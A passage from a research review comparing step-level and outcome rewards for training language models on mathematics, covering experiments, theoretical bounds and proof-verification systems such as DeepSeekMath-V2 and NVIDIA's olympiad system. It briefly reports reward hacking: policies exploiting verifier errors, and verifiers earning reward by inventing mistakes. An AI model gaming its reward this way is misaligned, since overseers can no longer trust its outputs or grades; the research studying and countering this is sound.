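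Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements over GRPO of about 20% for the 1.5B policy and 12% for the 7B policy. These are averages of relative gains on six tests. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6. About two thirds of the 7B policy's 12% comes from solving three AIME problems instead of two. Judging by the published percentages, its whole gain seems to be about a dozen problems out of 1,300. On MATH-500, the 1.5B policy rose from 39.8% to 41.6%, but Dr.GRPO, an improved outcome-only method, reached 44.4%.

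The baselines are also weak. Qwen2.5 models of these sizes solved 54.4% and 76.8% of MATH-500 in one attempt in the model-size experiments of Liu, Gao and colleagues, but only 39.8% and 61.7% here after outcome-only training. The limit of 512 tokens per solution in training may have held back the smaller policy. Agrawal and colleagues trained only small added matrices for the 7B policy, at a low learning rate, so the three 7B runs may hardly have changed the model.

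The benefit of step rewards was clearest when the answer check gave almost no signal. Agrawal and colleagues picked out 2,969 MATH problems on which every attempt by the 1.5B policy still failed after one pass of GRPO, and trained a fresh copy on those alone. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 20.0% with outcome-only training, 35.0% with VeriGate, and 36.4% with the PRM's product score for the whole solution. This supports the idea that step rewards matter most where the policy is too weak for its training problems.

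### Checking steps against known solutions

Two other studies from 2026 avoid learned verifiers. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, July 2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K and rewarded the model for the share of its steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution. The model solved 63.7% of the test problems when trained with this step reward alone, and 53.8% when trained only with a reward for correct final answers. Mixing the two rewards gave 61.1% with a weight of 0.9 on the step reward, 57.4% with 0.5 and 49.3% with 0.1.

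The ten-point gap is about 130 problems. Before training, the policy scored 33.1%, but it had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so that score isn't a fair baseline for either run. The step-rewarded policy's higher accuracy did not come with better reasoning. In a sample of 45 questions, 22% of its solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% of the outcome-rewarded policy's. Uesato and colleagues, by contrast, found that process feedback gave a 70B policy similar accuracy and sounder steps on GSM8K.

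In *ConsensusBench*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a more useful test of the disputed claim, because they applied the same method to three sizes of Qwen3 base model. For each training problem, they collected correct solutions from several strong models and extracted the intermediate results that those solutions shared. The step reward is the share of these results that appear in the policy's solution. The table gives the average gain across the three ways they combined this reward with the answer check. DAPO is a modified version of GRPO. The pooled test combines problems from GSM8K, MATH-500 and two AIME competitions.

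| Policy | Outcome-only method | MATH-500, outcome only | Average gain | Pooled test, outcome only | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO | 49.2% | 9.5 | 73.4% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 54.4% | 5.8 | 83.0% | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 76.0% | −1.3 | 81.7% | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DAPO | 53.6% | 2.1 | 75.4% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | DAPO | 58.4% | 3.9 | 84.1% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | DAPO | 70.6% | 4.3 | 85.1% | 2.7 |

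Yan and colleagues conclude that the method helps the 1.7B policy less than the larger ones, which they think can better attend to both rewards at once. This holds on the pooled test and for DAPO on MATH-500, but with GRPO on MATH-500 the gain shrinks steadily as the policy gets larger and disappears at 8B. The pooled result is also doubtful because most of the test problems come from GSM8K, where the outcome-only 8B policy trained with GRPO scored 79.1%, compared with 92.1% for the 4B policy. Much of the 8B policy's gain therefore comes from its unusually low baseline.

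They also report that gains increase with difficulty, but that depends on how gains are measured. For the 4B policy with DAPO, the best of the three combinations raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 76.7% to 83.7% on easy problems, from 62.8% to 71.5% on medium ones, and from 41.8% to 49.3% on hard ones. From easy to hard problems, the relative gain doubles, the gain in points stays between 7 and 9, and the share of errors removed falls from 30% to 13%.

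### Results by size of policy

The next table lines up the other studies by the size of the starting policy. All the baselines use an exact answer check.

| Study | Policy | Source of step rewards | Test | Outcome only | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palandye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reference solutions | GSM8K | 53.8% | 10.0 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 7B PRM | MATH-500 | 39.8% | 1.8 |
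| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7B PRM | MATH-500 | 61.2% | 3.2 |
| Setlur and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 9B progress verifier | MATH | – | Over 7 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7B PRM | MATH-500 | 61.7% | 0.7 |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7B PRM | MATH-500 | 69.8% | 2.2 |
| Setlur and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 9B progress verifier | MATH | – | Over 7 |

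The table shows no clear trend with policy size. The two studies that used an existing PRM found gains about one point smaller at 7B than at 1.5B, a difference that a second training run could easily reverse. Setlur and colleagues found no decline between 2B and 9B, and in *ConsensusBench* the direction of the trend depends on the test and the training method. The gain seems to depend more on where the step rewards come from. In most of these runs, rewards from reference solutions or from a verifier trained for the particular policy gave larger gains than an existing PRM.

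The policies in these comparisons all have 9 billion parameters or fewer, and none solved more than about 78% of MATH-500 after training. The disputed claim is mainly about much stronger models, and the only evidence here about those is DeepSeek's account, which gives no figures.

No study varied the reliability of the answer check while keeping the policy fixed. The runs without an answer check are the closest test, and their results depended on whether the step rewards were reliable. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced the check with the PRM's score for the whole solution, the 1.5B policy's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 39.8% to 14.2%, and restoring the check for groups with mixed results brought it back to 39.6%. Palandye and colleagues took their step rewards from known solutions, and their policy did best with no answer check.

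## What theory predicts about policy strength

In the training runs, step rewards helped most on problems where every attempt by the policy failed. Theory offers an explanation, because several formal results depend on how often the policy already gets a whole answer right. The papers reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions. One proves that outcome labels are nearly as useful as step labels, while others prove that learning from outcomes alone can take exponentially more data.

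### Finding a right answer to learn from

A policy that learns only from correct final answers has to produce one first. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) calculated how many reward queries this takes, where a query is one check of whether a full or partial answer is correct.

In their setting, each problem has exactly one correct answer, a sequence of N steps (single tokens in the paper) with k choices at each step. With outcome rewards, the learner can check only the finished sequence, while process rewards let it check after every step. The base model, which is the policy before reinforcement learning, supplies attempts. The policy is a linear model on fixed features. A margin condition makes the task learnable by requiring that some choice of weights score the correct next step at least γ above every alternative, provided the earlier steps are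 correct.

Suppose the aim is an average error rate of ε. Set aside the share ε of problems on which the base model is least likely to write the correct answer, and let α be its chance on the worst problem that remains. Define β in the same way, but with the chance of the correct next step at the hardest point of each answer. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of queries that suffices is

- (1/α + 1/ε) / γ² with outcome rewards,
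- (N/β + 1/ε) / γ² with process rewards.

The proof treats reinforcement learning as supervised learning plus a search for correct sequences. An attempt with zero reward leaves the weights unchanged, so the policy learns only from correct sequences, just as it would from worked examples. The margin condition limits the policy to about 1/γ² mistakes before it has nearly mastered the task. Finding the correct sequence after each mistake takes about 1/α attempts with outcome rewards. With process rewards, the learner retries each step until the check accepts it, which takes at most about 1/β tries at each of N steps.

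For some tasks and base models, any outcome-based method needs at least about 1/(αγ²) outcome queries, so a different algorithm cannot do much better.

### From a guesser to a strong policy

On a problem with N = 10 steps and k = 4 choices at each step, a uniform guesser gets each step right with probability 1/k, or one in four, and the whole answer right with probability k^−N, or about one in a million. Without step checks, it needs about a million complete attempts to find the answer. With them, it needs about 40 tries at single steps.

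The table repeats this calculation for better policies, assuming that all ten steps are equally hard. It gives the average number of steps a policy writes before it has one correct answer.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of a right answer | Steps written, outcome checks | Steps written, step checks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0001% | 10.5 million | 40 | 262,144 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 10,240 | 20 | 512 |
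| 70% | 2.8% | 354 | 14 | 25 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 93 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 29 | 11 | 2.6 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 17 | 10.5 | 1.6 |

The advantage of step checks fades quickly as the policy gets complete answers right more often. It fades even sooner if checks are the scarce resource, because one outcome check covers all ten steps. If the policy gets each step right 80% of the time, it needs about 9 outcome checks or 12.5 step checks to solve the problem. The two methods need the same number of checks when the policy solves the whole problem about 8% of the time, or about 1% for a 100-step problem. For an N-step problem, step checking therefore uses fewer checks only when the policy succeeds less than roughly once in N attempts.

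The savings from step labels also depend on how the difficulty is spread over the steps. Suppose the policy gets nine steps right 99% of the time and the tenth only 1% of the time. It then needs about 109 checks on average with either outcome or step labels, so step labels save almost no queries. With two such hard steps out of ten, it needs about 10,800 outcome checks but only 208 step checks. Step labels save queries when a problem has several hard steps because the policy can retry each one separately instead of having to get them all right in one attempt.

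A high average success rate does not remove the need for step labels, because α describes the problems the policy still fails. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base model barrier. They prove that, for some tasks, no pre-training method can raise α above k^−N at the error rate ε unless it uses about 1/(γ²ε) worked examples. With that many, ordinary supervised training achieves an error rate of about ε, so outcome-based training can add little.

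The barrier appeared in a small experiment on an artificial task with 128 steps and 32 choices per step. The base model had almost no chance of success on 4 of the 32 kinds of problem. Outcome rewards left its success rate on those four at zero, while process rewards raised it.

The evidence from real models is weaker. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu sampled 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem from Qwen3-8B before and after its post-training. Post-training generally raised success rates, but both versions failed all 64 attempts on some problems. They take this as a sign that post-training did not reach beyond what the base model could already do. But 64 attempts are too few to distinguish a problem the model solves once in a thousand tries from one it never solves, and outcome rewards could still help with the first kind.

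### When outcome labels are nearly as good

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies a learner that has only a fixed set of solutions to learn from. Each solution has H steps, and each step earns a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Process supervision gives the learner every step's reward, while outcome supervision gives it only the total.

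Their method looks for a step-reward function whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. The learner fills in the missing step rewards with this function and then uses any standard algorithm that needs them. The theorem limits the error this introduces. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated average reward of any policy differs from the true one by at most a constant times

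H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n),

where n is the number of solutions in the data, M is the number of candidate reward functions, and C measures coverage. To keep the error fixed when solutions double in length, the learner needs about eight times as much data. That is a polynomial increase, not an exponential one. Learning from true step rewards also requires data in proportion to C in the worst case, so Jia and colleagues conclude that process supervision has no large statistical advantage in this setting.

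The result is surprising because the fitted function might give one step 0.3 too much and a later step 0.3 too little, and the total would still match. The proof rules this out for states that are common in the data. Many different beginnings lead to such a state, and many different continuations follow it. If the error varied across beginnings, no single set of continuations could cancel it every time, and the totals would stop matching. So the error before each common state has to be nearly constant. States where this fails are rare in the data, and a new policy can visit them at most C times as often as the data does. The proof applies this factor of C once per step and adds up the results, which avoids a factor of C^H.

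### What coverage means for a language model

The coverage constant C is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes an action in a given state to how often the data contain that action in that state. If a good policy takes some action in half its solutions and the data contain it in a tenth of theirs, C is at least 5.

Whether C is small depends on what counts as a state. Suppose the data in the ten-step example come from the uniform guesser. If the state is just the position in the sequence, the data contain the correct action at each position a quarter of the time, so C is 4. For a language model, though, the state is normally all the text so far. The full correct sequence appears in about one in a million solutions, so C is about a million. Jia and colleagues point out that when each new token is added to the context, their mild coverage condition essentially becomes the much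 stricter condition that the data cover whole solutions. The theorem still holds, but C can then grow exponentially with solution length.

A stronger policy satisfies the condition more easily. Suppose the data are the policy's own solutions to a problem, and the target policy writes only the correct ones, in the same relative proportions. The largest ratio, C, is then 1 divided by the success rate. C is 1,000 at a success rate of 0.1%, 20 at 5%, 2 at 50% and 1.1 at 90%. But a strong policy that makes the same mistake in every attempt at a problem covers the correct solution no better than a weak one does.

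The theorem also assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, which fits partial credit better than mathematics. A ten-step solution with one uncorrected mistake earns 0 from an answer check, not 0.9. An answer check can fit the theorem if every step except the last gets zero reward, but then the step rewards contain no more information than the outcome. PRMs instead learn from labels that record whether each step is correct, so the equivalence doesn't show that these labels are worthless.

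Jia and colleagues also analyze step rewards based on a helper policy's chance of success. If each step's reward is how much it changes that chance, as Setlur and colleagues proposed, the best policy under the step rewards is also the best under the true reward, whether the helper is weak or strong. This is because a policy's total step reward averages out to its own average true reward minus the helper's, which is fixed. If the reward is instead the helper's chance of success after each step, as in Math-Shepherd's graded labels, the best policy under it can earn a true reward at least 1/3 below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1.

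The guarantee covers the target of training but not its speed, which still depends on how clearly the helper distinguishes the policy's good steps from its bad ones.

### Learning while exploring

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to a learner that collects its own data. When the problem has good coverability, meaning that a single data distribution would cover every candidate policy well, outcome rewards need only about H times as many attempts as step rewards do in the best comparable analysis. But the learner has to estimate rewards and plan its exploration together. If it first fits a reward model and then uses it to explore, it may never collect the data that would correct the model's mistakes.

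Chen and colleagues also show that the equivalence can fail badly. They construct two-step problems in which rewards depend on d unknown parameters. With step rewards, a learner needs about d²/ε² attempts to come within ε of the best policy. With outcome rewards alone, the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with d. The proof shows that the outcome version is as hard as a known problem in which nearly every action earns the same reward and only those close to a hidden target earn more. Learning from outcomes can therefore be impractical even for very short solutions if the total reward lacks the information that step rewards would provide.

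### How far back an outcome can reach

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) is mainly about process length. It treats reasoning chains and factory production lines as the same kind of process, and studies how many final outcomes a learner needs to tell whether a given step was good.

The model describes a partial solution by its meaning, so that two wordings of the same argument count as one state. The next state depends only on the current one, and the last state determines the outcome. Two hypotheses about step t, "sound" and "faulty", lead to different distributions of states immediately after it. Δ² measures this difference, using a statistic called the χ²-divergence, and telling two distributions apart takes roughly 1 divided by their divergence in samples. Each later step then shrinks the difference, because good and bad partial solutions sometimes lead to the same next state. If every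 step leaves at most a fraction η of the divergence, the outcomes after H steps differ by at most η^(H − t) × Δ². With n outcomes, the learner can judge only steps within about

ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

steps of the end. Emadi calls this distance the critical horizon. With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, it is about 110 steps when η is 0.9 and 32 when η is 0.7. Doubling the number of outcomes adds only about seven steps when η is 0.9.

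The paper doesn't study policy strength directly, but its bound on η makes the effect of strength easy to calculate. Suppose a partial solution is either sound or ruined, the policy keeps a sound one sound with probability p at each step, and a ruined one can't be repaired. Then η is at most p, because an early step affects the outcome only if every later step succeeds, so its effect shrinks by a factor of p with each later step. In this example, with the same million outcomes, a policy with p = 0.99 can learn from the outcomes of solutions up to about 1,150 steps long, compared with about 110 for a weaker policy with p = 0.9.

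Self-correction shortens the horizon. If at each step the policy keeps a sound solution sound 95% of the time and repairs a ruined one 30% of the time, η is at most 0.65, and the horizon falls from about 220 steps without repairs to 27. Outcomes then contain little information about early mistakes, but mainly because those mistakes seldom change the outcome, so the short horizon is a weaker reason to collect step labels.

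In this model, solutions longer than the critical horizon need some intermediate checks, but not one at every step. If the horizon is 32 steps and a solution has 100, checks after steps 25, 50 and 75 are enough to keep every step within range of a check or the final outcome.

The theorem also gives the learner less information than a real verifier has. The learner only counts outcomes, but a verifier also reads the solution, and can apply what it learned about steps near the end of one solution to similar steps near the beginning of another. Uesato and colleagues found something similar in 2022. Their ORM's predictions after each step agreed with human step labels more often than with the outcomes it was trained on. A policy can also improve without every step being judged, as R1-Zero did when DeepSeek trained it on long solutions.

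### A relation between policy and problem

These results are compatible because they assume different situations for the learner. Jia and colleagues give the learner data that already contain good solutions, while Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu make it search for them, so it writes many wrong answers even with a perfect answer checker. This is why they call their barrier computational rather than statistical. Emadi argues that the equivalence theorem does not cover reasoning chains, because C grows exponentially with chain length when each step may fail.

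In the simple cases above, whether outcome learning is practical depends on the policy's whole-answer success rate, p. Searching for an answer takes about 1/p attempts, and the coverage constant is also 1/p. In the example without repairs, the first step's effect on the outcome shrinks by nearly the same rate.

How often a policy gets a whole answer right depends on both the policy and the problem. A policy that gets 99% of its steps right solves a 1,000-step problem about 0.004% of the time. A policy that gets 37% of its steps right has about the same chance on a ten-step problem. By this theory, both need step labels, although one policy is far stronger. The advantage of step labels should shrink as policies improve on a fixed set of problems, and return when problems become long or hard enough that correct answers are rare again.

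Agrawal and colleagues' experiment on problems that a 1.5B policy always failed is consistent with this. So is their finding that the choice of training problems affected the failure rate much more than policy size did. These are the only direct tests among the training studies, and both used small policies. The theorems concern learning, so they do not predict how well a PRM will choose among finished solutions.

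### Errors in the step labels

All the favorable results for step labels assume accurate or nearly accurate labels. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume exact step rewards and leave open how to learn them. Their setting also has only one correct answer per problem, which makes checking a step simple. A real mathematics problem has many valid solutions, and an unusual step may be the start of one.

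Emadi shows that noise in the checks acts like extra distance. A check that mistakes sound for faulty, or faulty for sound, 20% of the time keeps at most 36% of the remaining signal. When η is 0.9, this has the same effect as moving the check about ten steps further away. The penalty is modest, and more data can make up for it, but only because the errors are random. Lee and colleagues' theorem, in which a PRM's errors accumulate with length, suggests a larger penalty when a solution's score depends on many noisy checks.

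A fixed error rate also does more damage with a stronger policy. Suppose a verifier correctly judges 90% of right steps and 90% of wrong steps. For a policy that gets 25% of its steps right, the verifier flags 70 steps in every 100, and 67.5 of those are wrong. For a policy that gets 95% right, it flags 14, but 9.5 of those are right, so about two thirds of the flags are mistaken. Zhou and colleagues found that strong policies also make mistakes that are harder to spot. The accuracy needed to make step labels useful therefore rises as the policy improves, and the theorems don't account for this.

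The verifier's errors are not random during training either, because the policy learns to exploit them. This kind of reward hacking led DeepSeek to drop PRMs. Collecting more samples from such a policy only reinforces the mistakes.

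## Step-level checking of proofs by the strongest models

Policies seldom get a long, difficult proof entirely right, and theory predicts that step labels help most when complete successes are rare. Proofs also have no final answer to check with a program or to use for majority voting, the baseline that PRMs failed to beat on the solutions of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A person or a model therefore has to read the argument, however strong the policy is.

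A model that checks every step of a proof need not be a PRM. A PRM learns from step labels and scores every step. A proof verifier also reads every step, and may comment on many of them, but it may give the whole proof a single grade and may have learned only from such grades. A verifier trained that way is a generative ORM in terms of its training labels, except that a proof counts as right when an expert found its reasoning sound. The ORM with the stricter labels in Lightman and colleagues' 2023 rerun was much the same. A successful proof verifier is therefore evidence that checking the reasoning helps, but not that step labels do.

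### Training DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, uses a proof verifier. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a cycle with four parts.

1. **The verifier.** DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems, had an existing model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. The verifier writes an analysis of the key steps, then a grade. Its reward is 1 minus the distance between its grade and the expert's.
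2. **The meta-verifier.** A verifier can earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right grade for a mistake that isn't there. Mathematicians therefore graded the verifier's analyses too, and DeepSeek trained a second model on those grades to judge whether the reported problems are real and justify the grade. Multiplying the verifier's reward by this model's score means that an invented mistake can earn nothing.
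3. **The generator.** This model starts from the verifier's weights, and it writes a proof followed by an evaluation of that proof. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's grade for the proof, plus 0.24 times the quality of the self-evaluation. If the verifier gives the proof 0, the generator still earns 0.24 for admitting and correctly explaining the flaw, but nothing for claiming that the proof is perfect.
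4. **New labels.** As the generator improves, its mistakes get harder to spot. DeepSeek runs the verifier many times on each new proof and has the meta-verifier check the problems it reports. A proof gets the lowest grade that enough confirmed analyses support, or 1 if no reported problem holds up. Unclear cases go to experts or are dropped. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the human graders.

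The meta-verifier comes closest to process supervision here, because it evaluates the content of a check as well as its result. By its own scoring, it raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, but the verifier's grades did not become more accurate.

### 64 proofs with 64 checks each

For the hardest problems, the final generator writes and checks all the proofs itself. It starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. In every round, the search keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average grades and pairs each with eight analyses from its checks, preferably ones that report a problem. The model writes a revised proof from each pair, producing 512 new proofs per round. The search ends after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passes all 64 checks.

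Requiring all 64 checks to pass makes the test very strict. If each check has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw, 64 independent checks will all miss it about 0.1% of the time. But if each check raises a false alarm on 5% of correct proofs, only about 4% of correct proofs will pass. The rule is therefore practical only if the verifier rarely reports errors that don't exist, and the meta-verifier is used to train it not to. Checks by one model are not independent, however, so a flaw that the model cannot recognize will pass all 64.

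With this search, the model solved 5 of the 6 problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs.

DeepSeek did not run the search without the verifier, so how much the verifier contributed to these results is unknown. The closest experiment used 31 problems from the IMO 2024 shortlist. The proofs improved substantially as the limit on successive attempts rose from one to eight, and the proofs the model rated best were better than average. However, DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, so the scores would not reflect any mistakes it overlooks.

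### An ablation from the Nemotron system

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on this question. It describes NVIDIA's olympiad system, which scored 30 out of 42 at IMO 2026, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Like DeepSeekMath-V2, the system uses a verifier that grades each proof 0, 0.5 or 1 without scoring individual steps. The system combines a general model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with two specialists trained from it, one by supervised learning and one by reinforcement learning. About 70% of the supervised specialist's 414,890 training examples were checks of proofs or checks of other checks. The reinforcement learning largely followed DeepSeek's reward design but dropped the reward for self-evaluation.

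Moshkov and colleagues tested parts of the system on 30 problems worth 210 points, graded by a jury of three outside models. The reinforcement-learning specialist earned 135 points when it wrote 128 proofs per problem and submitted the one it rated highest. Doubling the number of proofs raised this to 139 points. Eight rounds of checking and revision raised it to 180.

The critiques therefore seem to add much more than extra samples do, although the comparison is not exact. Eight rounds can produce about 1,000 proofs per problem, and nobody tested 1,000 independent ones. The longer run also checked each proof more often. The general model reached 162 points with the same eight rounds and none of the special training, so most of the score did not depend on that training.

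Moshkov and colleagues also measured the verifiers' mistakes on 300 proofs, again using the outside jury as the standard.

| Verifier | Full grades needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-learning specialist | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Supervised specialist | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialists (the submitted system) | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
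| Both specialists | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The specialists accept far fewer wrong proofs than the general model, but they reject most of the correct ones. When a proof needs only 12 full grades out of 16 to be accepted, their error rates are close to the general model's. The margins of error are wide, but much of the effect of the special training seems to be that it makes the specialists stricter, not better at finding mistakes. Strictness is still useful in this search, because a rejected proof stays in the pool for revision, while an accepted one ends the search.

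Agreement among the checks did not rule out serious errors. One of the 25 proofs that the submitted system accepted was worthless, and a counterexample refutes its main claim. All 24 checks by the three models had given it full marks. At the IMO, the system's verifier and the outside jury both put the total at about 32 points, two above the official 30. The whole difference came from problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave the submitted proofs one point each.

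### How many checks are worth running

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, had language models grade each of eight finished proofs repeatedly and picked the proof with the highest average grade. Selection accuracy rose with the number of grades up to about 32 per proof and then levelled off.

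Grading hundreds of candidate proofs 32 times each takes too many model calls, so they first ran a knockout tournament in which the model compared two proofs at a time. Cutting 256 proofs to 16 takes 240 comparisons, and grading the 16 finalists takes 512 calls, compared with 8,192 for grading all 256. They tested this on a 2025 US olympiad problem at the limit of what their policy, GPT-OSS-120B, could solve. The method picked a correct proof half the time, while a baseline without the extra compute never did.

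On very hard problems, GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 proofs by GPT-OSS-120B, a much weaker model, although all 48 contained critical errors. Taking a majority vote over five checks or giving GPT-5 a reference solution did not fix this. At that error rate, if 5% of the policy's proofs are correct, only about a quarter of the accepted proofs are correct, even if the verifier accepts every correct one.

Mahdavi and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a 30B judge on human grades. With their default prompt, its F1 score on one set of proofs rose from 37 to 69, but a stricter prompt had achieved 69 without training. On problems with final answers, the share of accepted solutions that were correct rose only from 60% to 63%. They suspect that the judge mostly learned to recognize missing justifications and to be stricter, an explanation that fits the error rates of the Nemotron specialists.

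Benchmarks for this skill can be misleading too. On one test set, Mahdavi and colleagues got 65% accuracy, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1, from a rule that rejected any proof whose problem contained the word "triangle" and accepted the rest only if they contained a row of three dashes.

### Finding mistakes in frontier models' proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests step-checking on harder material. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which have no short final answer. Experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. A step counts as right only if it is correct, is properly justified and does not rest on an earlier mistake.

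The table gives results for some of the 29 verifiers. Balanced accuracy averages a verifier's accuracy on right cases and its accuracy on wrong cases, so guessing scores 50%. The last column uses the same F1 score as ProcessBench.

| Verifier | Type | Single steps (balanced accuracy) | Whole solutions (balanced accuracy) | First mistake (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Prompted model | 86.5% | 89.7% | 69.7 |
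| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted model | 83.4% | 85.7% | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Prompted model | 78.1% | 83.9% | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 55.8% | 66.8% | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 57.6% | 63.1% | 32.5 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | PRM | 53.1% | 55.9% | 28.7 |

The 72B PRM had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, so its score for finding the first mistake fell by more than half. It had learned from older models' solutions to problems with short answers, and it judges without writing out its reasoning. The result is strong evidence against using 2025 PRMs on frontier proofs. It is weaker evidence about step labels themselves, since no PRM in the test had trained on proofs like these.

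Stronger models' solutions were also harder to check, as Zhou and colleagues had found on ordinary problems. All three frontier models caught mistakes more easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than in those of the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at finding mistakes in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions, which is a concern for systems that use one model to both write and check. Still, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it wrote correctly, so checking seems to be easier than proving.

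Longer checks helped more than repeated ones. When gpt-oss-120B used high instead of low reasoning effort, its F1 on single steps rose from 61 to 75. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick checks by gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. Repetition did help Mahdavi and colleagues, but they averaged the grades to rank proofs. Unlike a majority vote, an average still reflects a mistake found in only a few checks, and under DeepSeek's rule a single objection blocks a proof.

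### Asking for a verdict on every step

Models can be asked to judge each step of a proof without step-level training, but three studies disagree about whether this helps. Pandit and colleagues asked models to find the first mistake in a proof, either directly or by labelling every step. Labelling every step raised GPT-5's F1 from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered the F1 of a weaker model, Seed-OSS-36B, from 45.2 to 33.6. Step-checking tended to help strong verifiers most, the opposite of the pattern for policies, where weaker models tended to benefit more.

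Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B split each proof into steps, judge each step separately, and accept the proof only if every step passed. The share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 74% to 89%, but the share of correct proofs that were accepted fell from 79% to 36%, and F1 dropped from 76.0 to 51.7. PRMs have the same problem with false alarms on long solutions.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tests step-level checking on 21 AI-written proofs, 10 of them flawed. The proofs answer problems from FirstProof, a set of research questions that mathematicians had solved but whose solutions they had not yet published. Sun's agent expands each step into a detailed argument, listing which facts come from the proof and which from outside. It accepts the proof only if it can complete every step this way.

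| Method | Flawed proofs accepted (of 10) | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) | Correct verdicts (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole proof | 2.3 | 2.7 | 16 |
| Sentence by sentence | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Step-by-step agent | 0 | 3 | 18 |

The figures are averages over three runs with GPT-5.4 models. The agent was the only method that accepted no flawed proofs, though sentence-by-sentence checking accepted only one. The agent rejected three valid proofs because they relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated, such as the assumption that a certain matrix has no zeros on its diagonal. Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when simply asked to find flaws or gaps, but suspects that its training included discussions of the problems.

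### Step supervision or the models' own judgement

One objection to the argument from proofs is that these systems rely on the general reasoning of strong models, which can judge proofs without step labels. Several results support this objection. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), for example, describes a loop of verification and refinement that solved 5 of the 6 IMO 2025 problems with ordinary releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, far more than the same models solved without the loop.

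Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent, has a similar design. A generator writes a proof, a verifier criticizes it, and a reviser repairs it, in what *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls a "think-verify-correct" loop. All of it runs on Gemini Deep Think, so the verifier is a general model in that role, closer to a proof verifier than to a PRM. Aletheia solved 6 of the 10 FirstProof problems and four of Paul Erdős's open problems. These results are for the whole loop, so they don't measure the verifier's contribution.

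*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports a test that removed the separate verifier from a system of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents working on ten research tasks. The agents that proposed results also judged them, using the verifier's instructions, and reported seven solved tasks. A fresh verifier then rejected one of the seven. The comparison is small and has no matched run of the full system, but it suggests that an independent verifier still catches mistakes missed by the agents that proposed the results.

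The objection is weaker if general mathematical ability does not make a model a good checker. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-4B model by reinforcement learning to solve problems. Its accuracy at solving them rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it became slightly worse at checking on four outside benchmarks. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, had found that an older 7B model's ProcessBench score rose as it learned to solve problems.

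Their main experiment trained the same 4B model on step labels for proofs, which makes it a generative PRM. They got the labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language:

1. A Claude model writes a proof in one attempt, pairing every sentence with a line of Lean code. It gets no feedback from Lean, so the mistakes are its own.
2. Lean checks the code, and the labels follow the first-error rule, with Lean's first failure as the first wrong step.
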